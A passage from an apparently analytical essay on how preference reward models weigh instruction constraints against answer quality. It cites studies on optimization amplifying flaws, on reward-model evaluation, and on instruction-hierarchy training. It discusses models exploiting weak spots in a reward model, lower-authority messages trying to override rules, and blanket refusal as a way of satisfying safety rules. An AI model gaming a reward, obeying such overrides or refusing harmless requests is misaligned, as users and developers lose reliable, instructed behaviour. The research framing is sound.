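| Full explanation, over the word limit | 10% | 8 | No | **8** | 8 |
| Good explanation within the limit | 30% | 6 | Yes | 7 | **9** |
| Circular answer | 60% | 3 | Yes | 4 | 6 |

With a weight of 1, the over-limit explanation wins whenever the drafts include one, which has a probability of $1-0.9^n$. With a weight of 3, it wins only if the drafts include one and no good compliant explanation, which has a probability of $0.7^n-0.6^n$. This is how often the selected response breaks the limit:

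| Number of drafts | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 11% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | almost 0% |

The results change when the weight crosses 2, which is the difference in quality between the two good explanations. A weight of 1.9 gives the same results as 1, and 2.1 gives the same results as 3. If quality is measured on the Bradley-Terry scale, raters at a weight of 1.9 would choose the over-limit explanation over the good compliant one only about 52% of the time, yet best-of-16 selection picks an over-limit explanation in 81% of cases.

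An error could easily be big enough to cross the turning point. In the earlier model of missed violations, raters who noticed a violation valued compliance at 3 points, but the reward model learned a value of only 1.17.

### Is the exchange rate the problem?

Any method that ranks imperfect responses has to trade quality against instruction following at some rate. Even a checker that tests only instruction following sets a rate, because it gives quality no weight. With preference scores, it is mostly true that nobody chose the rate. The InstructGPT guidelines, for example, left raters to make their own trade-offs.

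A single score doesn't have to trade helpfulness against instruction following at the same rate for every prompt. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that valid JSON matters more when the output goes to billing software than a 50-word limit does in a casual question about the Moon.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise preference-based alignment in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but they accept that a single reward can work in narrow contexts where people know how to weigh one value against another, such as correctness against verbosity in maths homework. They expect such a reward to fail when developers apply it outside the context in which people gave their judgments. The danger for constraints is therefore that a reward weighs them wrongly against other qualities, or is applied to prompts where its weighting doesn't fit.

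### Does optimization favour violations?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a flaw more common. They studied models that agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorems apply to any flaw. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Best-of-n selection changes the frequency of the flaw by

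$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

The covariance is positive when flawed responses are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, so selection makes the flaw more common. (The formula assumes that no two responses tie, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the Moon figures.) Selection can't amplify a flaw that the original model never shows. Average rewards don't always determine whether the flaw becomes more or less common, because a few flawed responses with very high scores can dominate under strong optimization.

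*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether violations are overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses. One test in its Preference Proxy Evaluations uses pairs of responses to the same IFEval prompt, where one response passes the checker and the other fails. Nine of the leading reward models at the time chose the passing response in 54% to 64% of pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that favours longer responses. The reward models did this poorly even though each prompt began with a statement that it was extremely important to follow all instructions exactly.

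Still, every one of the nine scored above 50%, which counts against the argument in its general form. Suppose half of a model's drafts comply and the reward model picks the compliant one from a mixed pair 60% of the time. Choosing the better of two drafts then raises compliance to

$$0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 55\%.$$

A perfect checker would raise it to 75%. So the reward model misses most of the possible gain, but it doesn't make violations more common.

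The argument is stronger when compliance noticeably lowers quality, as in the Moon example. An average over many IFEval prompts can hide those cases because some of IFEval's limits are very loose. This may partly explain why preference training improved constraint following in Tülu 3 but slightly harmed it in the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

### Does a small error always grow?

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 5. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, a smaller lead has less effect. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high rewards.

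Applied to the three kinds of Moon draft, this gives the following shares of over-limit responses:

| Weight on compliance | Before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10% | 25% | 87% |
| 2.1 | 10% | 22% | 2% |

With gentle training, the small difference in weight has little effect, and both shares rise mainly because circular answers almost disappear. With very strong training, the results are close to those of best-of-16 selection. A larger error does damage sooner, and a weight of 1 would give a share of 45% even at $\beta = 1$. The third step of the argument therefore holds for strong optimization or large errors, but a developer can limit the effect of a small error by stopping training early.

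### What predicts the result of training?

Frick and colleagues also tested which measurements of a reward model predict how much people will like the model trained with it. They had each of the nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and used the scores to build preference pairs. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, one on each set of pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

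The published scores for the nine models give these correlations:

| Reward model's accuracy at picking | Correlation with the trained model's Arena score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 0.75 |
| The response people voted for, all prompts | 0.71 |
| The response people voted for, instruction-following prompts | 0.64 |
| The response that passed IFEval's checker | 0.16 |

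Frick and colleagues correlated rankings and found that a reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes was the best overall predictor of whether people would like the trained model. MATH was the best single benchmark with checkable answers. The reward model's ability to recognise compliant responses was a poor predictor, although its accuracy in predicting votes on instruction-following prompts was a fairly good one.

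With only nine models, though, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the IFEval correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.74, and leaving out one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, changes the correlation from 0.16 to −0.17. The training prompts also included 500 from MATH and none from IFEval, which may have made MATH accuracy look more important.

The experiment is also partly circular as a guide to alignment, because Frick and colleagues treat human votes as the ground truth, which favors reward models that predict votes well. They didn't report whether the trained models followed more constraints. A model could have gained votes while getting worse at following word limits, and the experiment wouldn't have shown it.

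Another of their results supports the worry about weak spots. When they scored each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt, the correlation with the Arena score reached 0.80. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, training with a reward model that is good on average but poor at detecting violations could still lead a model to commit them.

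Malik and colleagues examined how well RewardBench 2 scores predict reward models' performance in actual use. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks. A model's average RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly (0.87) with the average quality of the responses it chose, but the correlation was weaker for IFEval.

Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted performance after reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model with 17 different reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about 60.3, the level DPO reached, so a higher-scoring reward model brought little extra benefit.

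Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when they came from a different line of post-trained models than the model being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model with a high score for precise instructions will produce a model that follows constraints better.

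### Preferences as the best summary of what users want

Frick and colleagues use votes as the ground truth, reflecting a common view that preferences are the best available summary of what users want. A vote can account for things nobody thought to write down as a rule, such as a Chatbot Arena voter's reason for setting a word limit.

There is also a theoretical argument, based on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences and the AI system's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions:

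$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers don't collect these preferences. Harsanyi's theorem concerns how people rank outcomes that affect their lives, while a rater only compares two pieces of text. Their example is users who say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. This is evidence of what users would enjoy, but whether the model should write the stories also depends on legal and moral reasons.

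A missed word limit is a simpler case of the same problem. A rater who never counted the words hasn't expressed a preference for exceeding the limit. The best defence is to aim for what people would prefer if they knew about the violation. That target is reasonable, but the raw preference score is only a fallible estimate of it.

### Preferences combined with explicit standards

On a second view, preferences are useful evidence about qualities that are hard to define, while explicit standards cover the conditions someone has stated. Peng and colleagues apply this view by adding checkers' verdicts to a reward model's score.

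Adding the two still leaves an exchange rate. A stricter approach is to use the constraints to decide which responses are allowed, and preferences to choose among them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a team at OpenAI unrelated to the one behind IFDecorator, give a rule for the first part. It starts with all possible responses, $\mathcal{B}_0$, and goes through the sources of instructions from the highest authority to the lowest. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that source $i$ accepts, then

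$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each source's instructions rule out the responses that violate them, unless that would leave no responses. A preference score could then pick the best of those that remain. For the Moon prompt, this method would select the good compliant explanation whenever the drafts included one. But with four drafts, there is about an 11% chance that it would select the circular answer and discard a full explanation that ran slightly over the limit.

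The most serious objection is that checkers are proxies too, so the theorem about flaws applies to them. Checker-only training, for example, produced empty answers.

Shapira and colleagues suggest treating a verifiable reward that favours a flaw as badly specified. That is right in principle, but it is hard to write a program that tests whether a text explains the Moon's phases. Mixed rewards reduce the problem but also somewhat weaken constraint following. The reason to combine the signals is therefore that they tend to fail in different ways, and this holds even if neither is correct.

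### Preferences as the wrong kind of target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment at all. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change with time, context and the influence of others. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

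They also argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When raters compare two responses for helpfulness, they are usually making what the paper calls "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, about how good each response is as an example of assistance, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. On this view, a rater who overlooks a broken word limit has misapplied a standard, much as a diving judge would by missing a bent knee.

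*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026) objects that standard training optimizes a fixed snapshot of preferences while users and the world keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while using AI systems. A system could then score well by changing what people want. For instance, if a model always wrote long answers, some users might stop asking for short ones, and its ratings would rise even though its behaviour hadn't improved.

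The best reply is that the standards of a good assistant also have to come from somewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest training systems on human judgments of ideal assistance, and the people making those judgments will still miss instruction violations and favor long answers, as they do when giving preferences.

But it can change what developers ask raters. For instance, developers might ask a separate question about each standard. For word limits, this view differs little in practice from a target of informed preferences, because both count an unnoticed violation as an error. The views differ more when someone's informed preferences change over time or would harm other people.

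### From word limits to weightier instructions

A word limit and an instruction such as "never delete files without asking" are both explicit constraints, but models can break them for different reasons. A model that slightly exceeds a word limit has often miscounted, but it doesn't need to count to avoid deleting files. Exceeding a 50-word limit is therefore weak evidence that a model would ignore a restriction on its actions.

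A habit of ignoring instructions to produce a more impressive result would be more worrying, since it could apply to any instruction. Researchers could test for this directly by training a model to ignore word limits and checking whether it also starts to ignore safety rules. *IH-Challenge* provides related evidence by doing the opposite, training a model to obey small rules.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on GPT-5-Mini. In most of the tasks, a message with higher authority set a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or returning valid JSON, and a message with lower authority tried to make the model break it. Python programs provided the rewards. These are some of the results:

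| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Followed the system's instructions over a user's | 84% | 95% |
| Followed the system's instructions over a developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Practice with trivial rules evidently carried over to safety policies, which a simple program can't grade. This is evidence of a link between minor and important instructions, but only in which instruction the model prioritizes under pressure. Guo and colleagues chose rules that were easy to satisfy so that failures wouldn't come from a lack of skill, so their results don't suggest that teaching a model to count words would make it safer. The results also come from a single model, and the training included some other tasks to preserve its general abilities.

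A model can obey a safety rule by refusing everything, just as it can obey a word limit by writing almost nothing. To discourage blanket refusal, the training also included tasks that penalised the model for refusing harmless requests. Without these tasks, the average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The last two rows of the table matter most for judging whether preference scores are a sound target. A developer who chose between the two versions by user preference or chat win rate would have kept the original, which behaved unsafely about nine times as often. The drops in those scores are small and may reflect a change in style more than a dislike of obedience. But they show that a preference score can fall while a model becomes much better at following an important policy.

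Preference comparisons also have trouble teaching a rule that should never give way. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one breaks a safety rule, and raters choose the safe one 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward difference of

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6.$$

A response that breaks the rule will get the higher reward if it is more than 4.6 points better in other ways. The 1% of mistaken choices is enough to create this tradeoff. Users may want such a tradeoff for a word limit. For a ban on deleting files, a developer can avoid the problem by withholding permission to delete them, so that the model can't break the ban even when doing so would earn a higher reward.
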